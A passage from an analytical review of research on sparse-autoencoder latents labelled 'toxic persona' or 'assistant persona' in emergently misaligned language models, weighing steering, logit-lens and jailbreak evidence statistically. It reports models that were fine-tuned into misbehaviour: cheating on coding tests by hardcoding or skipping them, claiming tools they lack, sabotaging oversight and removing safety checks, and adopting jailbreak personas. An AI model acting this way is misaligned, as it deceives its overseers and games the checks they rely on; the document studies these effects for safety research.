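The chat-token result is better evidence because, at the start of an assistant message, there is no explanation yet for the latent to respond to. However, the latent could still represent "an explanation comes next". A simple test would be to ask for a poem, or give the assistant the role of a pirate, and measure the latent at the same token. If its activation stayed high, that would support the label "assistant"; if it fell, "explanatory content" would be the better label.

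Both names may be right, but for different models. OpenAI trained the SAE on the base model of GPT-4o, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot and probably had no established assistant character to represent. The latent may have represented explanatory writing in the base model, and later training may have reused it for the assistant's usual manner, which "assistant persona" would describe.

Of the other nine latents that best re-aligned the misaligned models, four concern advice and two concern answers in question-and-answer text, which fits the assistant explanation. But the nine also include "sad news", "quotes in official announcements" and "formal documentation". Reducing misalignment therefore isn't enough to show that a latent is part of an assistant persona, and the effect of #-1 (misalignment and incoherence both below 1% in all the misaligned models) doesn't establish that its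 label is correct.

### Convergence or choice

| Evidence | "Provocative" latent | Latent #-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | political argumentation | explanatory content |
| Logit-lens tokens | outrage, screaming, revolt | Generally, Suggestions, Depends |
| Steered answers | provocative, aggressive, incendiary | clear, neutral, practical advice |
| Chat data | none given | start of assistant messages |
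| Final name | provocative | assistant persona |

The researchers present both names as conclusions from several kinds of evidence, and there is a good case for this. Each method has its own sources of error, and the errors are unlikely to coincide by chance, so a name that fits all the results deserves more confidence than one that fits only the passages. For the first name, heated language appears in the text, the tokens and the steered answers. For the second, each result is at least compatible with a helpful assistant.

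Agreement between methods supports a label only if disagreement would have counted against it. The researchers did not state in advance which evidence would decide a label, and they resolved the two cases differently. They chose the label "provocative" based on the steered answers. For #-1, the steered answers matched the old label, but the researchers changed it because of the chat data. With four kinds of evidence and no fixed rule for choosing among them, they had four chances to find a persona.

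Suppose a latent represents no character, but each of four independent methods still has a 30% chance of indicating one. All four would indicate a character only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴), but at least one would do so 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). A persona label is therefore strong evidence if every method had to support it, and very weak evidence if one was enough. For #-1, two of the four reasons support the persona name, and an ordinary preference for explanations could account for much of one of them.

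The methods seem to agree more on "provocative" than on "assistant persona". A broad name such as "heated rhetoric" would fit everything in the "provocative" column, whereas "assistant persona" seems to be one reading chosen from several, though perhaps the right one.

Vetter and colleagues provide some independent support for it. In Llama, Qwen and two Gemma models, they also found that misalignment fine-tuning suppressed latents with labels about the assistant's identity. Steering Llama with one of these latents, labelled as being about the assistant's claims to its role, cut misalignment after bad medical training from 22.92% to 1.67%. But steering Gemma 2 with a latent labelled "polite uncertainty markers", which doesn't describe a persona, reduced misalignment about as much, from 27.50% to 1.25%.

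The clearest agreement on a harmful persona comes from Vetter and colleagues. Latent 16410 in Gemma 3 27B is active on requests to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. When they steered with it, the model spoke as a self-proclaimed harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans. They then ranked a million web documents by how active each latent was on them, and this latent's top documents had the clearest focus on villainous characters. All three results suggest that the latent represents a character. The main weakness is that they deliberately looked for labels about jailbreaks and uncensored personas, and they describe this kind of selection as subjective.

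Evidence for personas can also come from a model's written reasoning, without using latents. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers, to make OpenAI's o3-mini give incorrect advice. In its reasoning, the trained model mentioned alternative characters, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona", on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice did. This makes the general persona explanation more plausible, but it is not evidence about the name of latent #10, which belongs to GPT-4o.

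### How often the two sides match

The two OpenAI latents were chosen for their effects, so studies of ordinary latents give a better idea of how often labels from text and labels from effects disagree.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, wrote labels from activating passages, logit-lens tokens, and the tokens whose scores changed most when they amplified the latent. The latent in their main example activates on sentences about business competition, but amplifying it promotes the concept of war. A reader would need both descriptions to arrive at "trade war" or "bidding war".

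Each label went through an input test and an output test. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, a judge received the label and three sets of text, one generated by steering with the labeled latent and two by steering with random latents, and had to pick the set that belonged to the label, which a random guess would get right a third of the time.

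Labels based on passages did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the sources generally gave the best results on both tests. This supports OpenAI's use of text and steering together, but the output test can't confirm that a latent represents a persona, because the text from random latents used for comparison is as easy to rule out as passages about cooking.

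The input and output sides are not independent, though. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 seemingly inactive latents with text constructed from output-side descriptions and tokens, and succeeded with 576. For 423 of these, one suggested token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. Only 70 responded to a sentence that a language model had written from the description. So the output side often reveals a word that activates a latent, but there is much less evidence that it reveals a wider concept, such as a persona.

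Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the passage and logit-lens labels of 100 latents by hand. Liu and colleagues, whose agent writes and tests labels for both sides, made a similar comparison for 215 latents. Both studies used SAEs from the same collection and included only latents whose two labels had passed their tests.

| Study | Relation between the two labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Similar: the labels match | 41% |
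| | Composition: they describe different aspects that combine | 23% |
| | Abstraction: the output label is broader | 23% |
| | Different: no clear relation | 13% |
| Liu and colleagues | Equivalent: the same core concept | 29.3% |
| | Shift: different concepts with a supported link | 63.7% |
| | Break: no established link | 7.0% |

In both studies, labels for the same latent match less than half the time, even when each label does well on its own test. The labels are rarely completely unrelated. Liu and colleagues' example of a shift is a latent that activates on "tourism" and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Their example of a break is a latent that activates on "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst".

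The share of breaks is probably too low, because the agent will sometimes find a link between input and output that isn't there. It keeps revising its account of the link until a judge finds it convincing or the agent stops. The language model that helps to classify the latent is then given this account along with the two labels. For example, one latent is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". The agent's explanation is that isolation evokes negative feelings, and Liu and colleagues count this as a shift, but the latent's input and output might be unrelated.

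The label "toxic persona" similarly links two observations. The latent is active on offensive passages, and steering with it makes the model talk like a villain. A villainous character would plausibly explain both, but evidence for the two observations doesn't establish that explanation.

To check their method, Liu and colleagues had two co-authors independently rate 40 latents. The two agreed closely on how plausible the agent's explanations were, with a weighted kappa of 0.841, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They agreed less on whether the relation was equivalence, shift or break, choosing the same category for 28 of the 40 latents, with a kappa of 0.576.

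These last two figures together imply that chance agreement was about 29%. With three categories, chance agreement can't fall below a third if both annotators use each category as often as each other, so these two must have used them at different rates. They probably had different standards for what counts as the same concept or as a real link. The 63.7% figure therefore depends considerably on who makes these judgments. People who agree that an explanation is plausible can still disagree about whether the latent represents one thing or two.

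By these definitions, the "provocative" latent looks like a shift, from political argument to incendiary language. Latent #-1 looks like an equivalence, from explanatory text to practical explanation, although it is the only one of the two that was renamed.

Liu and colleagues also found that in early layers, a latent's logit-lens tokens often resemble the words that activate it, while in late layers they come closer to the effect of steering. In the middle layers, neither the activating text nor the logit lens reliably indicates that effect. OpenAI's SAE is at the middle layer of GPT-4o, so its logit-lens lists are weaker evidence than steered answers. The match between tokens and steering for "provocative" is useful, but steering was still necessary.

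### Interpretability scores and steering

If input-side labels were good guides to effects, SAEs with better-scoring labels should also be better for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the OpenAI team, tested this with 90 SAEs for three language models. Their interpretability score is a version of detection. Their steering score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from a judge, each from 0 to 2, for whether a steered answer expresses the labelled concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

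Kendall's tau between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Tau is the share of SAE pairs where the SAE with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score, minus the share where it doesn't. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, against 50% by chance.

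The steering scores may matter more for persona labels. Without selection of latents, the average score for each of the three models was between 0.133 and 0.171 out of 2, so steering with an ordinary latent seldom produces fluent, relevant text about the concept in its label. The averages are low partly because each score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. A low score can therefore result from broken text as well as from a misleading label.

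Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed how confident the model was about its next token. Average steering scores rose to between 0.289 and 0.399. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability score and its percentage gain from this selection was −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears for the most effective latents.

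The calculation does not fully support that conclusion. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.1 to 0.3 and another's from 0.2 to 0.4. The first gains 200% and the second only 100%, although the second scores higher both before and after selection. Interpretability could therefore predict the final score even if it does not predict the percentage gain.

The study compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether a well-labelled latent steers better than a badly labelled one in the same SAE. The correlation also depended on how many latents were active per token, from 0.543 for SAEs with about 50 to −0.219 for those with about 520. OpenAI's SAE has 64 active latents per token, close to the level at which labels and steering agreed best. Even so, a persona label based on text still needs its own steering test, which the persona studies rightly ran.

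### Directions that start from a name

Researchers can avoid naming a direction afterwards by starting with the name. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, including both authors of the study of Llama and Qwen latents, took this approach in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They began with a trait such as "evil" and a written description of it. A language model turned the description into instructions that encourage the trait and instructions that discourage it. The researchers collected answers under both sets of instructions, averaged the activations, and subtracted:

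$$v_{\text{trait}} = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Researchers can steer with v as they steer with a decoder direction, but they don't need an SAE or top-activating examples to find v.

The descriptions can be quite specific about character, giving a motive as well as a kind of content. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines "evil" as actively trying to harm and manipulate people out of malice and hatred, and adds that evil entities take satisfaction in human pain. But the same list of personas includes "hallucination", the habit of making up facts, so the paper uses "persona" as loosely as the work on latents does.

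Researchers name the trait before they compute a persona vector, so they can't adjust the name to fit what they find. The risk is that the vector contains everything that differs between the two sets of answers, not just the named trait. Evil answers, for example, are probably also ruder, more dramatic and less likely to include a warning. A persona vector may therefore mix several traits under a clear name, which is a different problem from a latent that represents one trait but has the wrong label.

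Even a clear label such as "evil" can cover several characters, so two vectors that share it may represent different ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorts evil answers into four kinds, based on the psychologist Roy Baumeister's work: harm as a means to an end, attacks in response to a challenge, harm justified by ideals, and sadism. Attacks in response to a challenge and harm justified by ideals were rare. The overall mix was fairly stable during pretraining, but sadism became more common early on, when the vector's direction was also changing. The study concludes that differences in direction correspond to meaningfully different versions of the persona.

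Measuring the overlap between a persona vector and a latent with a similar name would be valuable, because the two names have different origins. Such measurements are hard to find. The published persona vectors can't be used to measure overlap with latent #10, because Chen and colleagues built them for Qwen and Llama, and vectors from different language models don't share coordinates. OpenAI would have to build an "evil" vector for GPT-4o to make the comparison.

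*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) connects the two approaches for a different model, a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek trained to reason. The method computes the average activation difference for a personality trait, decomposes it with an existing SAE, and ranks the latents that express or suppress the trait. The top-ranked latents are the most relevant to the trait direction, but even the first may not be equivalent to the trait. If a trait vector were spread evenly over 25 latents at right angles to one another, each would have a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with it (1/√25), and one of them would still rank first.

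The cosine similarity between a vector and a latent's decoder direction should be compared with the best match expected by chance. Llama 3.1 8B has activation vectors with 4,096 entries, and Arditi and Chen's SAE for it has 131,072 latents. If the decoder directions were random, the best match for any given vector would have a cosine of about 0.07. Real directions aren't random, so the true baseline is probably somewhat higher. A cosine of 0.2 would so suggest a real but partial connection, and about 0.8 would be needed to argue that the "evil" vector and an "evil persona" latent have nearly the same direction.

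A high cosine similarity between latent #10 and an ordinary "evil" vector wouldn't show whether the latent represents character or content, because evil answers differ from good ones in both. To separate the two, researchers could build one vector by contrasting villains with equally polite heroes, and another by contrasting offensive with inoffensive text in which nobody plays a character. If latent #10 were much closer to the first, that would support the label "persona" without relying on anyone's reading of the passages. If it were closer to the second, "toxic speech" would be the better label.

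## Whether labels predict behaviour beyond the activation data

A persona label would be most useful if it helped someone predict a model's behaviour better than they could from the activation data alone. The studies of persona latents don't formalise the question of whether labels do this, so the formulation that follows is new.

### What a label can add

Let A be a latent's activation data, meaning the passages that activate it, how strongly they do so, and the latent's activation shift. Let L be its label, and let Y be a behaviour that nobody has measured yet, such as whether steering with the latent makes a model recommend crimes. If the labeler writes L from A alone, perhaps with some random choices along the way, then

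$$P(Y \mid A, L) = P(Y \mid A)$$

An ideal reader already draws every conclusion about Y that A supports, so the label tells them nothing new.

Real labels can still be useful, partly because labelers have background knowledge. A language model that identifies a passage as the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak can also describe how that character usually behaves, even if the passage stops after one sentence. Labels also save readers time, since they can search the labels for "villain" instead of reading 40 passages for each of 2.1 million latents.

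Whether a label helps in practice is an empirical question. One fits a predictor to A alone and another to A and L together, then compares their average errors R on held-out cases:

$$G = R(f_A) - R(f_{A,L})$$

A positive G means that the label helped, and a negative G means that it misled.

Suppose that 20 of 100 latents cause misalignment under steering. A reader who can't tell them apart gives each a 20% chance, for an average squared error of 0.16. Suppose also that 40 of the latents have alarming labels, and that 16 of those 40 cause misalignment, compared with 4 of the other 60. A reader who uses the labels gives the two groups chances of 40% and about 7%, which lowers the error to about 0.133, so G, the reduction in error due to the labels, is about 0.027. But if the reader could have made the same split by skimming the passages, the error without labels would also be about 0.133,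 and G would be zero, even though the labels are just as accurate. A correlation between labels and behaviour therefore doesn't show that the labels add predictive information. Showing that requires a comparison with a reader who has the same data but no labels.

A test of a persona label must also use behaviour the labeler hasn't seen. Wang and colleagues had already steered with latent #10 when they named it, so the name's fit with those steered answers doesn't count as a successful prediction. To test whether the word "persona" adds anything, the test must compare "toxic persona" with a label like "toxic speech", since any label that mentions toxicity would probably predict better than no label.

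### Latent #10 as a detector

Wang and colleagues report several ways in which latent #10 predicts something about a model, but most of these predictions would hold even if the latent had no label.

| Finding about latent #10 | Role of the label |
|---|---|
| Its activation shift separates misaligned models from aligned ones | none |
| It rises when 5% of the training data is bad | none |
| It rises in a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks | none |
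| Steering with it makes wrong advice more probable | none |
| It is more active on persona jailbreaks than on other jailbreaks | defines the comparison |
| Steering with it increases some kinds of misbehaviour and not others | could have predicted which kinds |

Averaged over the 44 evaluation prompts, the shift in latent #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. For the top latents, a single evaluation prompt was enough to classify a model accurately. These results are partly expected, because the team had ranked the latents by how much their activation rose in nine misaligned models, so the top latents were likely to separate those nine from the aligned models.

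The experiments with mixed data are a fairer test. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones. The health mixtures used subtly wrong advice, which had played no part in the ranking. The activation of latent #10 rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health and 75% for code. The latent's activation therefore gave a warning before the behavioural evaluation detected any misalignment, but the label "toxic persona" did not make that warning any earlier.

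In one case where a warning would have been useful, the name "toxic persona" seems a poor guide to the kind of misbehaviour to expect. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that cheat by changing, skipping or hardcoding tests. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but the "toxic persona" latent (#10) was more active in it than in a comparison model that didn't cheat. The cheating model did misbehave in other ways. It was more likely to answer as if it had used tools it didn't have, to remove safety checks in the scenarios it was given, and to invent facts about events after its training. Someone who saw "toxic persona" rising would probably have looked for cruelty and malice, which is roughly what the main evaluation tests for.

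Latent #10 was also not very active in some models that gave bad answers. These were versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on human-written data, such as code from public repositories and answers to maths questions, and their replies were often incoherent and sometimes misaligned. Wang and colleagues infer that this is probably a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment. The inference is reasonable, since fine-tuning on harmless human data had much the same effect, but low activation of latent #10 still doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

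Steering the original GPT-4o with latent #10 made it assign higher probability to the answers in every wrong-advice dataset, and lower probability to those in almost every correct-advice dataset. The size of this change could be used to classify advice as wrong or correct, with an area under the precision-recall curve (1 for a perfect classifier) of 0.82 for single prompts and 0.91 when averaged over 6,000. This supports an important step in the persona explanation of why fine-tuning activates the latent, which is that strengthening this direction helps a model fit bad advice. But the results would be the same if the direction represented a hostile style instead of a persona.

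### Persona jailbreaks and prompt length

The jailbreak comparison is the best candidate for a test of a prediction that depends on the word "persona". Wang and colleagues took 15,000 jailbreak prompts collected by other researchers and 15,000 ordinary instructions. They had o3-mini decide which prompts were persona jailbreaks, then used the latent's highest activation on any token of a prompt to tell the groups apart. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.96 for separating persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions and 0.93 for separating them from other jailbreaks.

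Both figures could be too high because of prompt length. A longer prompt has more tokens, so it is more likely to contain one with a high activation. The persona prompts were probably longer, because o3-mini's instructions required a persona "which is described in detail". The paper doesn't mention any control for length.

To get a rough idea of how much this could matter, suppose the latent's activation did not depend on content at all, and was an independent draw from the same distribution on every token. The probability that a prompt with n tokens had a higher peak activation than one with m tokens would then be n/(n + m). Persona prompts 24 times as long as ordinary instructions would give an AUROC of 24/25, or 0.96. To reach 0.93 against other jailbreaks, they would have to be about 13 times as long.

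A length ratio of 24 is conceivable in the first comparison, because ordinary instructions are typically short and a jailbreak can run to several hundred words. A ratio of 13 between two kinds of jailbreak is much less plausible. Real activations on neighbouring tokens also tend to be similar, which weakens the effect of length. So length could explain a large part of the 0.96, but it probably can't explain the 0.93 without another factor, such as the nastier tone of the persona prompts. Repeating the analysis with prompts of equal length would show how much length contributes, and would need no new model or SAE.

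Even a clear result would not show whether the label had improved the prediction. Someone who had read the latent's top chat passages, which include jailbreaks, might have expected persona jailbreaks to score highest without seeing the label. To test this, one could give two groups of readers the same passages, show the label to only one group, and ask both to rank several kinds of prompt by how strongly each would activate the latent.

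### Behaviour profiles

A label that describes a character should predict which kinds of bad behaviour go together. Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with different latents and gave it a broad set of prompts, each aimed at a particular kind of misbehaviour. They call the resulting scores a misalignment profile. They didn't use the labels to predict the profiles, so any match between a label and a profile is judged in hindsight.

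Latent #55, "sarcasm in fiction", controlled how often the model gave satirical or absurd answers more sensitively than any other latent tested. Anyone who knew the label would have guessed something like that.

The label for latent #31, "sarcasm/satire", matches the model's behaviour less directly. Steering with this latent made GPT-4o give more factually incorrect answers. That is consistent with the label, since sarcastic people often state the opposite of what they believe, but a reader might equally have predicted accurate answers in an unpleasant tone.

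Latent #10, "toxic persona", made the model recommend more illegal actions without making it less accurate. In separate experiments on deception, steering with the latent increased sabotage of oversight and invented facts about recent events, but didn't make the model more likely to claim results from tools it lacked. One might expect a villain with consistent traits to lie whenever lying is useful, so these mixed results fit a little better with a direction for harmful content than with a whole character. However, a villain can be brutal and accurate, and the label is too vague for these results to confirm or refute it.

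The profiles of fine-tuned models are even harder to predict from labels. Models that Wang and colleagues trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in the two sarcasm latents (#31 and #55) and gave more satirical or absurd answers. Models trained on subtly wrong advice had more activity in the "understatement" latent (#249). These patterns fit the labels, but the comparison for latent #55 used only one fine-tuning run per dataset. No fine-tuned model's profile matched that of any single latent, so even a perfect label for one latent would leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

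### Choosing latents by their labels

Vetter and colleagues come closest to measuring what labels add, because they used labels to choose latents for steering and compared them with random ones. They fine-tuned four models on bad medical, legal and security advice and listed the 200 latents that rose most for each model in each domain. They read the latents' explanations and favoured those about jailbreaks, uncensored personas, harmful content, manipulation and sarcasm. This left 126 latents, which they added to well-behaved models at several strengths. For each latent, they recorded the highest misalignment rate at any strength that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%.

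For three of the models, they did the same with 50 latents drawn at random from the same pool of latents that had risen most.

| Model | Chosen by label | Induced misalignment | Mean best rate, chosen | Mean best rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | not reported | not reported |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 3.28% | 0.20% |

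The overall difference is 3.27 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.97 to 4.70), which is large and unlikely to be due to chance. A latent's rank by activation shift didn't correlate with its steering effect. A researcher who could test only 30 latents would therefore have done much better choosing them by label than at random, while choosing those with the largest shifts within the pool would apparently have been no better than random.

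Still, an alarming label usually didn't predict the effect, since 101 of the 126 chosen latents didn't induce coherent misalignment. In Llama, the four latents that induced it contributed about 84% of the sum used to compute the average, and the other 29 had a mean best rate of about 0.4%. Some of the 101 labels may nevertheless be true. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that steering several nearly unrelated directions together can reveal a role that single-latent steering misses, because the remaining latents compensate.

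The count of 25 successes is also slightly uncertain. The paper reports that, in the three models with a random baseline, chosen latents were 20.6 percentage points more likely than random ones to reach a misalignment rate of 5%, so at least 20.6% of the chosen latents must have reached it. But the appendix lists only 16 of those 97 latents (16.5%) as successes. Some latents that reached 5% apparently didn't count as successes, although one Gemma 3 latent with a rate of 4.38% did.

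### What else could explain the gap

The chosen latents differed from the random ones in more than their labels, because Vetter and colleagues gave priority to latents that had risen in several of the three domains. Such latents may be more likely to affect behaviour in general, whatever their labels. According to the appendix, 12 of the 25 successful latents were in the top 200 for all three domains, five for two, and eight for only one. So a latent didn't need to recur across domains to succeed, but we can't tell how much recurrence helped without the same counts for the unsuccessful and random latents. Matching the random latents to the chosen ones on number of domains would remove the problem.

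They also tested promising latents at additional strengths. Extra attempts can raise a latent's best rate of misaligned answers but not lower it, and a finer search is more likely to find a strength just below the point where answers become incoherent. This probably inflates the averages for the chosen latents, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the random latents produced almost no misaligned answers at any strength.

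A third difference is that Vetter and colleagues took their list of favoured topics from earlier work on GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen, in which researchers had found by steering that latents for jailbreaks and sarcasm can cause misalignment. The labels may have been most useful here in letting researchers apply that finding to other models. A latent's number means nothing outside its own SAE, so no one could have looked up "latent #10" in Gemma 3, but they could look for labels about jailbreak personas. The best evidence that labels helped in this way comes from the two Gemma models, because the Llama and Qwen experiments reused Arditi and Chen's SAEs, and Arditi and Chen had already reported three of the four successful Llama latents.

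This evidence does not show that G is positive for a reader who has the passages. The random baseline represents a reader who knows only that a latent is in the pool. A stronger baseline would have a language model read each latent's top passages and estimate how likely the latent is to cause misalignment, without writing or seeing a label. If the latents it chose were as good as those chosen using labels, the labels would have saved reading time without adding information.

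The experiment provides even less evidence about the word "persona". Only six of GPT-5's descriptions of the 25 successful latents use the word. The others mention subjects such as threats of violence, propagandistic praise, infidelity and the morality of gender roles. The median best rate is about 13% for the six latents and 12% for the other 19, which gives no sign that latents with persona labels are more powerful than those with other alarming labels. This comparison is rough, because it leaves out the unsuccessful latents, mixes four models, and relies on descriptions that may differ from the ones used in the selection.

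The evidence from individual latents is mixed. The study's strongest result supports persona labels. Steering Gemma 3 with latent 16410, "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", produced misaligned answers 62.08% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. In Llama, however, latent 87027, which Arditi and Chen called "evil persona", had the weakest effect of the four successful latents, at 7.08%, compared with 24.58% for "Propagandistic Praise". GPT-5's description of latent 87027 also mentions the "Do Anything Now" persona, so the word "persona" wasn't used only by people who had seen the steered answers.

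Labels also poorly predicted which latents could repair a misaligned model. Gemma 3's latent 6370 is titled "AI Colonization Briefing", and its description concerns artificial intelligence and science fiction. It had the weakest effect of the nine successful Gemma 3 latents when Vetter and colleagues added it to a healthy model. Yet subtracting it from misaligned models worked about as well as subtracting the jailbreak persona, or better.

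| Misaligned Gemma 3 model | No steering | Minus "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" | Minus "AI Colonization Briefing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 35.00% | 5.42% | 4.17% |
| Legal | 25.42% | 16.25% | 8.75% |
| Security | 27.08% | 6.25% | 7.08% |

Probably no one could have predicted this from the two labels, possibly because the SAE's label describes the topic on which the latent is most active, while the latent's direction also covers domination and contempt for humanity, as the logit-lens tokens ("totalitarian", "genocide") suggest. If so, the tokens would have been more informative than the label.

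### Training on the text behind a latent

If a latent represents a villainous character that the model learned from text, training on similar text might bring the character out. Vetter and colleagues tested this using their ranking of a million web documents, which stand in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data. For each of 23 successful latents, they fine-tuned the latent's own model on the 1,000 documents ranked highest for that latent. The latent's activation rose in 21 cases, and in eight it rose enough to reach the top 200.

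For three latents, fine-tuning models on the human-written documents that activated them most didn't reliably induce misalignment. To build the training examples, the team filtered the 50,000 most activating documents, had a language model write a question that each document could answer, and kept the 1,000 best pairs. GPT-4o-mini then removed web clutter while preserving the content and tone. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model that also gave incoherent answers 32.08% of the time.

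Misalignment rose when the models were trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, using each document only as a source of content. It reached 10.42% in Gemma 3, with 9.58% of answers incoherent, and 10.83% in Gemma 2 when that model was trained on pairs from Gemma 3's jailbreak-persona documents. Across the two Gemma models and two learning rates, training on synthetic pairs from the matching documents produced 50 misaligned answers out of 960, while pairs from random web documents produced 45 out of 1,920. The odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high with the matching documents (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.51).

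That interval is too narrow, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge. The answers come from one fine-tuning run per condition and only eight questions, so they aren't independent. All four comparisons point in the same direction, but only one is significant on its own. The comparison excludes Llama because the paper reports Llama's results for synthetic pairs from random documents but not for pairs from matching ones.

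The filtering is a bigger problem. Before the team made training pairs from the matching documents, a language model scored those documents for how far they normalise or advocate harm. The random documents apparently weren't filtered this way. Some or all of the difference could therefore come from the filter, which would find harmful text without an SAE. A better control would be documents with equally high harm scores that don't activate the latent.

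The test also evaluates the latents more than their labels, because the documents were selected by their activations. One could test the labels by entering "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" into a search engine, taking the top 50,000 documents, and repeating the procedure. If those documents worked as well, the label would describe the part of the latent that matters for training. This would probably fail for some latents. The sarcasm latents' top documents varied widely in subject and shared only a mocking style, which would be hard to find with a keyword search.

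The human-written text failed, which counts slightly against the simplest persona explanation, in which more text about villains means more villainous behaviour. Vetter and colleagues suggest that a character learned in pretraining may have to become tied to the assistant's role, and that answers in a chatbot's style could do this more efficiently than stories or blog posts. This fits the results, but the synthetic answers differ from the human-written text in both format and wording, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

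### Predictors that need no label

Outperforming random choice is a weak test of a label. Several methods choose latents, or describe what fine-tuning did, using only numerical data, so comparing labels against them is a stricter test.

One is the attribution score that led Dupre la Tour and Mossing to the "provocative" latent. For latent i at token t of the prompt, it is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

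Here a_t is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and d_i is the latent's decoder direction. The gradient g_t measures how the model's loss on the answer changes with the activation vector, and a lower loss means a more probable answer. The attribution is large when the activation vector points unusually far along the latent's direction and moving further would make the answer more probable. Suppose that, for a bad answer, the activation exceeds its average by 5 along this direction and the gradient along it is −0.22. The attribution is then 1.1, so removing the excess would raise the loss by about 1.1 and make the answer roughly a third as probable. If the attribution for a good answer to the same prompt is 0.1, the difference is 1.0, and the latent raises the probability of the bad answer relative to the good one.

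They compared the top 100 latents by this difference with the top 100 by activation shift. In both of their case studies, the attribution list contained more latents that could steer a model toward or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. They point out that this isn't surprising, because attribution, unlike activation shift, estimates causal influence. The estimate can be poor when the model's response to a change is far from linear.

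Attribution is a hard baseline for labels to beat because it measures how a latent affects the probability of particular answers, which labelers working from text never see. Unlike labelling, it requires examples of the bad behaviour. If someone already has such examples, labels might add nothing to the ranking. Nobody has reported testing this, though Vetter and colleagues have steering results for 126 labelled latents that could be used. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) also narrows the search numerically, first selecting latents by how much their activation changes on the same 44 prompts and then looking for those that are causally relevant.

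Even the SAE's weights contain some information about steering. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each latent had to be steered to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents whose decoder directions had many close neighbours generally needed weaker steering. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was −0.546 for 73 latents in Gemma 2 9B, and between about −0.16 and −0.27 in Llama. Crowding roughly predicted which latents needed stronger steering, but hardly predicted the strengths themselves. The paper's explanation for the correlation is that steering with one latent also moves the model along similar directions, which helps if the neighbours promote the same behaviour.

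Crowding could matter for the four sarcasm latents in GPT-4o. Their decoder directions are correlated, so they might be easy to steer with partly because they reinforce one another. This is speculative, since Khan and colleagues studied only refusal and didn't compare crowding with labels. But crowding takes very little compute to measure, so a test of whether labels predict steering should include it in the baseline.

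A more radical alternative is to use no latents. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues subtract a model's activations before fine-tuning from its activations afterwards, using only the first five tokens of each of 10,000 unrelated web texts. They average the differences at each position, translate the averages into related words, and steer the model with the averages. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words include "stocks" and "investments", and the steered answers include talk of risk even when the prompt asks for a joke about a barista.

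The researchers gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent could also send five prompts to the models before and after fine-tuning. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models, while an agent without the activation differences did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The researchers could grade these answers because they knew how each model had been trained, whereas persona labels have no known right answer.

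The method works less well on emergent misalignment. From the activation differences alone, with no prompts, the agent reliably detected bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models. The grading was also lenient, since an answer could pass by naming only the subject of the training data, such as medicine. A persona label is supposed to explain why a model trained on bad medical advice also praises tyranny, which "medicine" doesn't do. Activation differences may therefore reveal the training topic, while latents may suggest what the model generalised from it.

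The traces that Minder and colleagues found seem to come largely from overfitting to uniform training data. In models trained on false facts, adding one unrelated web text for every ten training examples greatly weakened the traces, and at equal proportions the agent no longer identified the purpose of the training. The persona studies may have the same problem, because they also rely on narrow fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues diluted their bad data with good answers from the same subject, so it is unknown whether the activation of latent #10 would rise as clearly during more varied training.
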